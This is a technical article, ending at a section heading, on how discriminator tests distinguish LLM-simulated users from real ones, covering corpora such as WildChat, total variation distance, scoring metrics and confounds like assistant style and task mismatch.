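# Classifier tests that separate simulated users from real ones

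## Simulated users, real users and the test between them

A user simulator is a program, today nearly always a language model, that writes the user's side of a conversation with an AI assistant. Developers use simulators to test or train assistants on more conversations than they could afford to collect from people. This depends on simulated users resembling real ones, which researchers often check with a classifier test. They collect conversations that people had with an assistant and others in which a simulator took the user's place, then train a second program, the discriminator, to label each conversation as real or simulated. They usually conclude that the simulator is unrealistic if the discriminator succeeds easily, and convincing if it does no better than guessing. The discriminator's score alone is not enough to support either conclusion.

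### Why testers simulate users

Some assistant failures appear only after many turns (a turn is one message by either party). In persona drift, for example, a model gradually moves away from the character its developer gave it. Li and colleagues found significant drift in 2024 within eight rounds of LLaMA-2-70B talking to itself, according to the summary in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026). *The Assistant Axis* (Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined drift in conversations closer to ordinary use. Three frontier models played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains. The researchers tracked the assistant's internal activations along a direction that separates its default character from other roles. The three assistants tested stayed near the default in conversations about coding or writing. They drifted away from it in therapy-like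 conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, whichever model played the user.

Logged conversations are a poor substitute for this kind of experiment. Long ones are scarce. In WildChat, a large public corpus, about 41% of conversations go beyond a single exchange and only 3.7% go beyond ten. A log is also fixed, so if a new assistant answers the third message differently from the old one, the fourth message may no longer make sense as a reply. Schatzmann, Georgila and Young (2005) similarly noted in *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems* that the best strategy for a dialogue system may never occur in the recorded data, however much of it there is. Live testing with people avoids the problem, but it is slow and expensive, and it exposes them to half-trained models.

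Lu and colleagues found that the content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the assistant's next reply fell along their axis. A simulator that writes messages unlike those of real users could therefore cause drift that real users would not, or fail to cause drift that they would. As a safeguard, a person inspected every transcript for naturalness, which is the most informal version of the classifier test.

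### Three kinds of simulator

Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026), in *ConvApparel*, a study of shopping assistants, write the job of any simulator as a conditional probability:

P(U_t | U_1, A_1, …, U_{t−1}, A_{t−1}; C)

Here U_t is the user's next message, the earlier U's and A's are the user's and assistant's messages so far, and C is the user's context, such as a goal or a set of preferences. They built three simulators that estimate this probability in different ways.

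A prompted simulator is an ordinary assistant model with instructions to play a user. It receives the goal, the conversation so far and some rules of behaviour, for instance that real users are seldom wordy. It needs no human data, which helps explain why it is the most common kind, as Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They also tried opening the conversation with a message that a real person wrote, and adding a randomly drawn persona, such as an impatient user. However, the underlying model was trained to be a good assistant. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flipping the Dialogue* that such models carry that training into the user's role and write cooperative, well-structured messages that few people would bother to type.

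The second simulator uses the same kind of prompt but adds human examples. At every turn, the program searches a corpus for the human conversations most similar to the current one (Meshi and colleagues used three) and pastes them into the prompt. The model's parameters don't change.

Fine-tuning changes a simulator's parameters by continuing to train an existing model on a smaller set of examples, so that it becomes more likely to produce outputs like them. Each example is a logged conversation cut off just before a user message, and the model learns to predict what the person wrote next. Meshi and colleagues conditioned their simulator on the conversation history alone. Naous and colleagues added a task intent, a short description of what the user wants, which GPT-4o wrote after reading the whole conversation. They deliberately kept the intent vague, because a simulator given a fully detailed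 one repeats it, while a tester cannot steer a simulator towards a task without any intent. They also trained their model to emit a special marker when the conversation is over. Simulators that are only prompted rarely signal the end at the right moment.

Reinforcement learning is the other common training method in this field. The model produces an output, some procedure scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Suh and colleagues trained assistants this way, using other language models to grade whole conversations between assistant and simulator. A developer can also train the simulator by reinforcement learning, using the discriminator's output as the score.

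### Where the human conversations come from

In a classifier test, "real users" means the people who wrote the reference corpus, the logged human conversations used for comparison. These people differ considerably from one corpus to the next.

Zhao, Ren and colleagues collected the conversations in *WildChat* (2024) by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a public web page, with no account needed, to anyone who agreed to the release of their conversations. The United States, Russia and China supplied the most traffic. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, about 62% of the English opening requests were for help with writing. The terms of access probably affected who used the service. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that a free service without a login might attract, among others, people on low incomes, people in countries that ban ChatGPT and people seeking explicit content. *Trust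 No Bot* (2024) also raises the concern that such a service might attract sensitive or disallowed uses.

LMSYS-Chat-1M, the other big public log, comes from the demonstration page of a model called Vicuna and from Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models. It covers 25 models, according to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), so many of its users had presumably come to try models out. Zhao and colleagues compared the two corpora:

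| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,039,785 | 1,000,000 |
| Users (WildChat's estimated from IP addresses) | 204,736 | 210,479 |
| Exchanges per conversation | 2.54 | 2.02 |
| Average length of a user message, in tokens | 296 | 70 |
| Share of turns in English | 53% | 78% |
| User messages that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged | 6.1% | 3.1% (from a sample of 1,000) |

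A fourfold difference in message length is large enough to matter to any classifier, and both sets of messages are logs of real use.

Research datasets with consenting participants are much smaller. PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues published in 2024 to collect feedback from a broad range of people, holds 8,011 conversations. Naous and colleagues used it to test how well a simulator trained on WildChat would predict people outside that dataset. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens (words or pieces of words) the model is choosing among, so lower is better. Their larger model scored 4.33 on unseen WildChat users and 7.42 on PRISM, though part of that gap could arise because PRISM's text is less predictable in general.

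Paid participants give researchers more control. For ConvApparel, researchers gave 897 contractors four shopping tasks each and told them to behave as if they were buying for themselves. People who don't need what they are shopping for may be easier to please, but the researchers could ask every participant afterwards how satisfied or frustrated they had felt at each turn, which an ordinary chat log does not record.

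Companies hold the logs closest to everyday use and seldom release them. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, analysed private logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and repeated the work on a later, larger release of WildChat so that others could check it. WildChat had a bigger share of heavy users than the Bing Copilot logs. Its later months also showed huge spikes in daily conversations, so Hicke and Tomlinson dropped everything from September 2024 onwards to exclude most of the activity that was not conversation. Some of the data that a discriminator learns to label as human may therefore not come from people.

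In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) measured how much such corpora differ by training a classifier to identify which of seven corpora a conversation came from. With the assistant's replies hidden and telltale placeholders deleted, the classifier was right 53.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% by chance. For three pairs of corpora, they also equalised the mix of topics, purposes, follow-up patterns and lengths, and accuracy fell by only three to six percentage points. Fine-tuned simulators inherit these differences. When Suh and Chang gave pairs of simulators the same intents and the same assistant, a classifier trained only on real conversations identified which corpus each simulator had learned from in 59% to 75% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. A simulator trained on WildChat therefore imitates WildChat's users and may not resemble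 other users.

### Training on one part and scoring the rest

Meshi and colleagues ran the test in close to its simplest form. They took their 4,146 human shopping conversations, generated 3,549 more with the three simulators, and labelled each one by its origin. They set aside a fifth of the conversations as the held-out set and used the rest as the training set. They then fine-tuned a small Gemini model, the discriminator, on the training set until its answers matched the labels. Only the score on the held-out set counts, because a large enough model can memorise the label of every training conversation without learning anything that applies to a new one.

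Interpreting the score requires knowing the chance level, which is the accuracy that guessing would achieve. It is 50% with equal numbers of real and simulated conversations, but in this mixture a program that always answered "human" would be right about 54% of the time. The Gemini model reached 57% with instructions alone, which is hardly better, and 99% after training on the full set. Even a crude classifier that looked only at single words and pairs of adjacent words reached 92%.

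This kind of discriminator estimates the probability that a user is human. A simulator's human-likeness score is the average of that probability over many conversations. The three simulators together averaged 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1.

When Naous and colleagues split WildChat to train their simulator, they first removed near-duplicates, which cut 478,498 English conversations to 384,336, and then kept all of each user's conversations on the same side of the split. A discriminator needs the same precautions, because otherwise it can score well by recognising one person's habits or a prompt that hundreds of people pasted in from the same website.

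### From Turing's judge to search logs

The criterion goes back to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to judge a machine by whether an interrogator could tell its written answers from a person's. Meshi and colleagues cite him as the inspiration for the human version of their test. Unlike Turing's interrogator, who could choose questions to probe wherever the machine seemed weak, a discriminator reads finished transcripts and has no control over what the assistant said.

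Researchers in spoken dialogue systems wanted telephone booking systems to learn by trial and error, which takes far more calls than anyone could record, so they built statistical models of callers. Schatzmann, Georgila and Young tested three such models against 697 real travel-booking dialogues. They generated 150 dialogues with each model and, without training a classifier, compared them with the real ones on measures such as dialogue length, mix of speech acts and success rate. The real dialogues came from four different booking systems, so they could treat the spread among those four as the range that a good simulator should fall within. These simple statistics were enough to separate simulated dialogues from real ones. The simulated dialogues varied too little in length, and the simulated callers said too few things that the system failed to understand. Under the two better models, the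 simulated callers also reached their goals more often than real callers but took longer, perhaps because real people hang up.

The same paper contains an objection that also applies to later versions of the test. A modeller who knows the average length of a real dialogue can make the simulated caller hang up after exactly that many turns, which matches the average even if the dialogue is nonsense. Using many statistics makes this harder, but the three researchers thought that even matching all of them would not guarantee realism.

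A trained classifier removes the need to choose the statistics one by one. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Simulated User Interaction and Search Behaviour*, applied one to simulated users of an academic search engine, whose logs held some eight million entries. They began with a standard statistical test, but it treated the simulated and logged sessions as coming from the same distribution, which made it hard to tell whether one simulator improved on another. They then converted each session into a list of numerical features that preserved some of the order of the user's actions, labelled it real or simulated, and trained several common classifiers. To score the classifiers, they divided the data into ten parts, held out each part in turn while training on the other nine, and averaged the results (tenfold cross-validation). A low score meant a better simulator. Modelling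 exploratory searchers separately from people making a quick lookup lowered the score.

Li and colleagues used a discriminator to train a dialogue generator in 2017, and Meshi and colleagues took their approach from that line of work.

### Two inferences to keep apart

A judge's ability to tell a simulator from people does not prove that the simulator is unrealistic, because two groups of real people can be almost as easy to tell apart. Suh and Chang trained a classifier to separate ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share, from a set that paid crowdworkers had written for Anthropic, and it was right 97.1% of the time. Meshi and colleagues obtained 99% for people against simulators. High accuracy shows that two collections differ, but whether the difference makes one of them unrealistic depends on what it consists of and on whether the people in the reference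 corpus are the ones the assistant will serve.

The other inference is that if nobody can tell a simulator from people, it can stand in for them. *TRACER* (2026), a paper on training user simulators, reports a case where the premise seems to hold. Annotators read pairs of dialogues based on the same user profile and picked the one they thought a person had written. They were right more than 98% of the time against general-purpose models, but only 49.5% of the time against the finished simulator, about what they would get by guessing. This result covers only those annotators, though. The Gemini discriminator in ConvApparel was also close to chance before it was trained, and afterward it identified the same simulators 99% of the time.

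Even a better judge could not show how a simulator will behave with a new assistant, since the transcripts only show how it behaves with the assistants that appear in them. Testers want simulators largely for assistants that do not exist yet, and Suh and colleagues found that the choice of simulator changes how well the resulting assistant does with real people. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) describes an early instance of the problem. Booking systems that learned from simulated callers came to ask for departure city, destination, date, time, airline and seat in a single question, which worked because the simulated callers answered all six parts. If the people in the recorded calls had never faced such a question, no comparison of transcripts would have revealed the flaw.

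## What a discriminator's accuracy measures

A discriminator's accuracy estimates how much the distributions of simulated and real conversations differ, and it usually underestimates the difference. The total variation distance measures this difference and determines the highest accuracy any classifier could reach. A trained discriminator's distance from that limit depends on how much it has learned, and the limit rises with the number of turns the discriminator receives.

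### From overlap to accuracy

Let P(x) be the probability that a real user writes turn x, and Q(x) the probability that the simulator does. Take any set S of possible turns, such as all turns containing the word "please", and compare how often the two sources produce a turn in it. The total variation distance, or TV, is the largest difference that any choice of S can give:

TV = max over S of [Q(S) − P(S)] = ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|

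Total variation distance (TV) is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when no turn could come from both. The difference in probability is largest for the set of all turns that the simulator writes more often than people do.

A classifier also chooses a set S, namely the turns it labels as simulated. If half of the test turns are simulated, it is right on a share Q(S) of that half and on a share 1 − P(S) of the human half:

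accuracy = ½ Q(S) + ½ [1 − P(S)] = ½ + ½ [Q(S) − P(S)]

The last bracket cannot exceed TV, so the best possible accuracy is ½ + TV/2.

Researchers who study the detection of machine-written text use the same result in other forms. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, state it as Le Cam's lemma: the rate of false alarms on human text and the rate of missed machine text add up to at least 1 − TV. A detector reaches that minimum if it knows P and Q and picks whichever source was more likely to write the text. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, take twice the lowest possible error, which is also 1 − TV, as the ideal measure of a text generator. (Their footnote on total variation leaves out the factor ½.)

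Suppose that simulated and human turns differ in only one respect: 70% of simulated turns begin by restating the assistant's last message, and 30% of human turns do. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. The best rule labels a turn as simulated when it begins with a restatement. This is right for 70% of the turns from each source, so the accuracy is 0.70.

### Why the estimate is usually low

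P and Q are unknown, so the set S that a discriminator learns in training is probably not the best one. Its true accuracy, meaning its accuracy on unlimited new data, is therefore at most ½ + TV/2, and so gives a lower bound on TV. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that a classifier with limited information can show that a generator is poor but not that it is good.

The bound on total variation (TV) distance can be very loose. ConvApparel's Gemini discriminator was close to chance before training and almost always right afterwards. Training the discriminator didn't change the TV distance, and the later accuracy implies it was at least about 0.98 both times.

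An accuracy near 50% can mean either that the conversations are nearly indistinguishable or that the classifier is too weak to tell them apart. A weak classifier might miss, for example, that a simulator's ninth message contradicts its second, because each message looks ordinary by itself. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes a trade-off in using classifiers to test whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. Flexible classifiers can find more complicated patterns, but they need more training examples, which leaves fewer for the test.

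Control runs help separate the two explanations. Lopez-Paz and Oquab applied the method to conference papers sorted by subject. When both samples came from the same subject, their neural-network classifier wrongly reported a difference in 0.2% of trials, within the 1% they had allowed. When the subjects differed, it found the difference practically every time. Near-chance accuracy on a simulator calls for a similar check, in which researchers plant a small known difference in some of the human conversations and see whether the discriminator, trained in the same way, finds it.

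### How evidence accumulates over turns

Suppose now that the discriminator receives several turns from one dialogue, and that each turn contains the restatement independently of the others. Every turn with the cue multiplies the odds that the dialogue is simulated by 7/3, and every turn without it divides them by 7/3. With an odd number of turns, the best rule is therefore a majority vote. For three turns, the probability that at least two of them in a simulated dialogue contain the cue is

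0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

The calculation for human dialogues is symmetric, so the accuracy is also 0.78. It rises to 0.84 with five turns and 0.92 with eleven, although the simulator hasn't changed.

TV on a single turn does not determine how fast the accuracy rises as turns are added. *PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017), a paper on image generators, proved that the total variation distance over m independent samples is at most 1 − (1 − TV)^m, and that this limit can be reached. A cue reaches it if one of the sources never shows that cue. If 40% of simulated turns contain a phrase that no person ever writes, TV on one turn is still 0.40 and the best accuracy is still 0.70, but a single occurrence anywhere in the dialogue identifies the user as simulated.

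| User turns available | Best accuracy, cue in 70% of simulated and 30% of human turns | Best accuracy, cue in 40% of simulated and no human turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.998 |

For this reason, a turn-level accuracy from one paper isn't comparable with a dialogue-level accuracy from another. A simulator that a discriminator detects with 0.70 accuracy on single turns may be no more realistic than one detected with 0.92 accuracy on eleven-turn dialogues. Two dialogue-level scores are also hard to compare if the dialogues differ in length. In *DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025), a discriminator's score for one fine-tuned simulator of mental-health chatbot users rose from 0.24 after the first turn to 0.80 after the tenth, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most WildChat conversations are short, so they give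 a discriminator little evidence to combine.

Chakraborty and colleagues calculated that, when the sources are close, the number of independent samples a detector needs grows in proportion to 1/TV², so halving the total variation distance (TV) between simulator and people quadruples it. In their tests on news articles and encyclopedia paragraphs, a simple word-count classifier's AUC rose from 73% to 97% when it received two passages from the same source instead of one. AUC is the probability that the detector ranks a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one. The gain is slightly more than one extra independent passage could bring to an optimal detector, so part of it must have another cause, perhaps that the classifier was far from optimal on single passages.

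Turns in a real dialogue are not independent, and the dependence can change the result in either direction. If a simulated user restates in every turn or in none, further turns add no information and the accuracy stays at 0.70 for a dialogue of any length. Chakraborty and colleagues model a weaker dependence, where each passage tends towards the average of the earlier ones. The required number of samples then grows with the strength of the dependence and the size of the dependent groups.

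But dependence between turns can also help distinguish simulated users from real ones. Suppose that both groups say "thanks" in half of their turns, but people do so at random, while each simulated user says it either always or never. TV for a single turn is then 0, so a discriminator that sees one turn at a time can't do better than chance, whatever its size or training. Over two turns, a simulated user always does the same thing both times and a person does so half the time, which makes TV 0.50 and the best accuracy 0.75. With five turns, the best accuracy is 0.97.

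### The margin around chance

Researchers measure a discriminator's accuracy on a limited number of held-out conversations, so a discriminator that only guesses can score above or below 50% by chance. On n balanced conversations, its accuracy averages 50%, with a standard deviation of √(0.25/n). Zhu and colleagues tested each of their discriminators on 400 sessions, which gives a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. In 95% of such tests, guessing would score between about 45% and 55% (within 1.96 standard deviations of 50%). ConvApparel's held-out fifth contains roughly 1,540 conversations, which narrows this range to within 2.5 points of 50%.

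These margins assume that the conversations are independent. They are too narrow if several sessions come from the same person or the same task intent, and much too narrow if researchers count each of 4,000 turns from 400 sessions as a separate case. They also cover only the variation from the choice of test conversations, not the variation from retraining the discriminator with a different random seed or on a different split.

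An accuracy of 52% on 400 sessions is consistent with guessing, but it doesn't prove that the discriminator is guessing. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give a formula for the test's power, the probability of detecting a difference that exists. Suppose the discriminator's true accuracy is 53%, and the researchers declare a difference when guessing would produce an accuracy that high less than 5% of the time. With 400 sessions, they would detect the difference about one time in three. They would need about 1,700 sessions to detect it four times in five.

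Researchers who want to claim near-equality have to test for it directly. They can decide beforehand the highest true accuracy they would tolerate, say 55%, and then check that the whole confidence interval lies below it. An observed accuracy of 50% on 400 sessions would just pass, since the interval ends at 54.9%, while 52% would fail. A pass applies only to the discriminator they used, because a stronger one might find a difference it missed.

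### Choosing a score

Accuracy treats a dialogue that the discriminator rates 51% likely to be simulated the same as one it rates 99%. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) lists this coarseness and the loss of data to training among the reasons why tests based on accuracy miss differences. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (Cai, Goggin and Jiang, 2019) uses the predicted probabilities instead, which brings its test close to a likelihood-ratio test, the most powerful kind when P and Q are known. Papers on simulators use several scores, which can differ widely for the same discriminator.

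AUC, the ranking score mentioned above, does not depend on a threshold or on the proportion of simulated conversations. It equals the success rate of a judge who sees one real and one simulated conversation and picks the one with the more human score, choosing at random if the scores are equal. When TV is 0.40, the best accuracy is 0.70, but the best AUC can be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.82. Chakraborty and colleagues give the upper limit as ½ + TV − TV²/2. Human judges often compare two conversations, as the annotators in *TRACER* did, while trained discriminators usually label one at a time. A judge who scores 80% on pairs may therefore be no better at telling real conversations from simulated ones than a discriminator that scores 70% on single conversations.

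The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between true and predicted labels. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. If the classes are balanced and both kinds of error are equally common, it equals twice the accuracy minus one. It is most useful when the classes are unbalanced, because a discriminator that calls everything human can then have a high accuracy but still has an MCC of 0. The balance can also shift within a test, because scores for the twenty-fifth turn cover only the dialogues that lasted that long, and simulated users may leave earlier or later than people.

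The human-likeness score, being an average of probabilities, is the hardest to interpret. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, showed that with balanced classes, the ideal discriminator assigns the probability

D(x) = P(x) / [P(x) + Q(x)]

If the simulator is perfect, the ideal discriminator gives every turn a ½ probability of being human. The target average for simulated turns is therefore 0.5, not 1, and an average above 0.5 is a sign of a problem with the discriminator. In the restatement example, the ideal discriminator assigns 0.3 to turns with the cue and 0.7 to turns without it, so simulated turns average 0.42 and human turns 0.58.

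These averages can be taken literally only if the discriminator is calibrated, so that 30% of the turns it rates at 0.3 are human. An overconfident discriminator might assign 0.05 and 0.95 instead, which would leave every label unchanged but lower the simulator's score to 0.32. Class balance affects the score even more. With nine human turns for every simulated one, a calibrated discriminator rates even a turn with the cue at 0.79, because most turns are human, and the same simulator scores 0.84.

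| Score for the restatement example | Balanced, calibrated | Balanced, overconfident | Nine human turns to one simulated, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| AUC, or success in pairwise choice | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| MCC | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Average probability of "human" for simulated turns | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.84 |

The accuracy of 0.90 in the last column comes from labelling every turn as human. (The MCC formula then divides zero by zero, and the usual convention is to report 0.)

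Most discriminators train on log loss, which penalises each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. Goodfellow and colleagues linked this loss to another measure of the distance between distributions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, or JSD. To compute it, one takes the average of P and Q, measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each from that average, and takes the mean of the two results. (The Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from M is the average of log [P(x)/M(x)] over turns drawn from P.) The quantity that their discriminator maximises has a best value of −log 4 + 2 × JSD. In terms of average log loss per conversation, the best result is

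lowest log loss = log 2 − JSD

A discriminator that always answers 50% has a loss of log 2, and JSD is the most that any discriminator could reduce that loss. In the restatement example, JSD is 0.12 bits out of a possible 1. A trained discriminator again gives only a lower bound on JSD, and poor calibration lowers that bound further. Log loss and accuracy can rank two simulators differently because JSD and TV are different distances.

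### When every simulator scores near 100%

TV reaches its maximum of 1 when simulated and real conversations have no overlap, whatever the reason. A simulator that imitates people perfectly except that it ends every message with two spaces has a TV near 1, and so does one that writes 500-word essays in answer to yes-or-no questions. A good discriminator will identify both about 100% of the time. Switching from accuracy to log loss doesn't distinguish the two simulators either, because JSD is near its maximum of one bit for both.

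Lopez-Paz and Oquab trained a range of image generators for between 1 and 200 passes over the data, then used classifiers to separate generated pictures from real ones. The classifiers were almost always right, whether the pictures looked good or bad, because all the generators left faint checkerboard patterns in the pixels. The researchers then replaced the pixels with features from a network that others had trained to recognise objects in photographs. With these features, the classifiers' accuracy varied between generators and was lower for those with better-looking pictures.

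Small differences near 100% accuracy are also mostly noise. The usual margin of error is unreliable there, since it shrinks to zero when the discriminator makes no mistakes. The Wilson interval avoids this problem, and *Synthesis parameter effect detection using quantitative representations and high dimensional distribution distances* (2023) applies it to this kind of test. For 400 correct answers out of 400, the interval runs from 99.0% to 100%. A simulator that the discriminator identified 398 times out of 400 (99.5%) is therefore not clearly better than one it identified every time.

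Dialogue length alone can push a discriminator's accuracy close to the maximum. A discriminator using the restatement cue scores 0.70 on one turn and 0.98 on twenty-five. Researchers comparing simulators on long dialogues can restore some of the difference between their scores by scoring only the first few turns, or by limiting the discriminator to features they care about. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest measuring how quickly the classifier learns, using the area under its accuracy curve during training. A difference that takes a thousand examples to find is presumably less obvious than one that takes ten, although learning speed also depends on the classifier's design.

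### One believable user, many times over

A simulator might always play the same user: a student who wants help with a cover letter, gives few details and becomes mildly annoyed by long replies. Each of its dialogues could be real, and a person who read them one at a time, without knowing the simulator, would have no reason to reject any of them. But if only 1% of real users are students like this, a discriminator trained on hundreds of simulated dialogues will learn that this student is nearly always simulated. If S is the set of dialogues with such a student, Q(S) is 1 and P(S) is 0.01, so TV is 0.99 and the accuracy can reach 99.5%.

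The simulator's individual dialogues are realistic but its population of users is not. A trained discriminator's accuracy combines both kinds of realism, so you can't tell from a high figure which is missing. An inexperienced human judge tests mainly the realism of single dialogues. Hashimoto and colleagues illustrate this with a generator that can produce only one sentence, which is plausible. Judges who don't know that it always produces the same sentence do no better against it than against a perfect generator.

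To separate the two kinds, they asked 20 crowdworkers to rate how typical each sentence was. They trained one classifier on these ratings alone and another on the ratings plus the probability that the generator gave each sentence. They then lowered the generator's temperature, a setting that makes it favour its most probable words, so its output became less varied. This made individual news headlines more convincing, but made the headlines as a group less like human ones. The accuracy of the classifier with ratings alone fell from 71% to 54%, while the accuracy of the classifier that also used the generator's probabilities rose from 74% to 87%. For replies in casual conversation, accuracy with ratings alone fell similarly, from 72% to 54%, but the rise with both features, from 72% to about 76%, is within the margin of error for the 200 sentences tested.

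Showing the discriminator several dialogues at once can also expose a narrow population. Lin and colleagues proposed this method for image generators, which often suffer from mode collapse, where they produce only a few typical outputs. They compare two hypothetical generators, described here as user simulators. The first never plays a fifth of the real kinds of user and plays all the others slightly too often. The second plays every kind, but half of them 40% too rarely and the other half 40% too often. TV is 0.20 for both, so the best possible accuracy on single dialogues is 60%.

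If the discriminator instead receives five dialogues at a time, all real or all simulated, the best accuracy is 84% for the simulator that leaves out a fifth of users and 67% for the one with the distorted mix. The omission is easier to detect because a single dialogue from the omitted group proves that the batch is real, while each dialogue from a distorted mix only shifts the odds slightly.

How much the mix of users matters depends on the test. A developer who wants to know whether an assistant can mishandle an annoyed student needs a simulator that plays that student well, and the other 99% of users are irrelevant. A developer who wants to estimate how often the assistant fails in everyday use needs the right mix as well, because believable dialogues with the wrong mix would give the wrong rate. Researchers can also measure the mix without a discriminator. *Measuring and Mitigating the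 Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) groups conversations by similar behaviour and compares how often real and simulated users fall into each group.

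## What the discriminator is shown and trained on

A discriminator's score depends on the simulator, but also on which parts of a conversation researchers include in the input, which conversations they compare and how they assign labels. A poor choice can make a realistic simulator easy to detect or hide the faults of an unrealistic one.

### Single turns, user turns and whole dialogues

The smallest input is a single user turn, which can show that a message is too polished, but not that it repeats an earlier one or ignores the assistant's question.

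A larger input consists of all the user's turns without the assistant's replies. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, used it for UserLM-2.0, a simulator they fine-tuned on WildChat and then trained further against a discriminator. This input shows repetition and how a user spreads a request over several messages, but not most replies that don't fit what the assistant said. If the assistant asks for a shoe size and the simulated user answers "black, please", the discriminator may classify the answer as normal because its input doesn't include the question.

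Meshi et al. and Zhu et al. gave their discriminators the whole dialogue, which makes such mismatches visible. But much of that dialogue is text the user didn't write, and any systematic difference in that text can also reveal the source.

### How assistant turns reveal the source

Human conversations usually come from existing logs, while simulated ones come from running the simulator against whichever assistant the researchers have available. WildChat's users talked to OpenAI's models, for example, while the simulators in the UserLM-2.0 study talked to Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba. A discriminator that reads both sides of the conversation can learn to recognise Qwen's style and label every such dialogue as simulated. It would then be right every time, even if the simulator copied a WildChat user perfectly. Gul and colleagues removed the assistant's turns because simulated conversations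 were perfectly detectable when those turns were included.

Even when real and simulated users talk to the same assistants, a discriminator can exploit differences in how often each assistant appears. In ConvApparel, people and simulators talked to the same two recommenders, one helpful and one deliberately unhelpful. People got the unhelpful one in about a fifth of tasks, but the simulated conversations that Meshi and colleagues generated to compare simulators were split evenly between the two. With those proportions and equal numbers of real and simulated conversations, a discriminator could reach about 65% accuracy without reading any user messages, by labelling every conversation with the unhelpful recommender as simulated and the rest as real.

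A similar doubt applies to Zhu and colleagues' report that discriminator scores rise over successive turns. Their simulated sessions used a fixed set of 14 chatbot models. If the real sessions involved a different mix, some of the rise could come from the accumulating chatbot replies rather than the users' messages.

Even after the assistant's turns are deleted, the user's messages still reflect what the assistant said. People who get long answers may ask for shorter ones, but a realistic simulator that talks to a terser assistant won't. The discriminator can then use this difference to tell simulated users from real ones, even though the change of assistant caused it.

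A stricter design gives the person and the simulator the same history. Researchers cut a logged conversation just before one of the person's messages, have the model write that message, and compare the two versions. Li, Monroe and colleagues did this with dialogue from film and television subtitles in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2017). Their discriminator received the same preceding lines followed by either the real reply or a generated one, so the earlier lines couldn't reveal the source. However, the model never continues from its own messages in this design, so faults that build up over a conversation don't appear.

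### Matching the tasks

If simulated users ask for different things than real users do, a discriminator can succeed by recognising the topic. About 62% of English opening requests in the WildChat sample were for help with writing. If only 20% of simulated requests were for writing help, the total variation distance between the two sets would be at least 0.42. A discriminator that labelled writing requests as human and all others as simulated would be right 71% of the time, however well the simulator imitated each user.

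The usual remedy is to derive the simulator's tasks from the real conversations. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) summarises what each real user was trying to do, such as writing a résumé for an accounts assistant position, and tells the simulator to pursue the same task. Gul and colleagues trained discriminators on one real and one simulated conversation for each task intent, which also keeps the classes balanced.

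Matching can itself introduce a difference. A summary of the whole conversation includes requests that the user thought of only after reading some of the assistant's replies. A simulator that receives this summary in advance can ask for everything in its first message, and the discriminator will then partly detect the effect of the summary. A vaguer summary reduces this problem, but the simulator must then invent details, which may differ from those that real users supply.

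Researchers also have to decide whether to show the discriminator the intent. If they do, it can penalise a simulator for leaving out part of the task, so its score covers completeness as well as style. Gul and colleagues gave the intent to the discriminator they used to train UserLM-2.0. They withheld it from the discriminators they trained for evaluation because they measured completeness separately and didn't want to penalise the same omission twice.

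### End markers, formatting and length

Some simulators end a conversation with a special marker that people don't write, so a marker left in the transcript always identifies the simulator. Gul and colleagues removed it before passing their simulated conversations to Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Editing the human data can also make simulated users easier to identify. Zhu and colleagues ran scripts over their real sessions to remove names, telephone numbers and email addresses. A prompted simulator that introduces itself by name would stand out against such a corpus, though the real users may also have given their names before the scripts removed them.

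While training UserLM-2.0, Gul and colleagues capped each simulated conversation at five user turns. Unless researchers cut the human conversations at the same point, the discriminator can identify any conversation with more than five user turns as human just by counting them.

Researchers can remove these differences before the test, but they may also remove real differences in behaviour. For a study with human judges, *PersonaForge* (2026), a paper on simulating users of AI agents, matched the number of turns across real and simulated transcripts and standardised their formatting. This prevents the judges from relying on formatting, but it also prevents them from detecting a simulator that stays in the conversation much longer than people do. To test whether simulated users leave at realistic moments, researchers should keep the original lengths and remove only artificial limits.

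### The same person or task in training and test data

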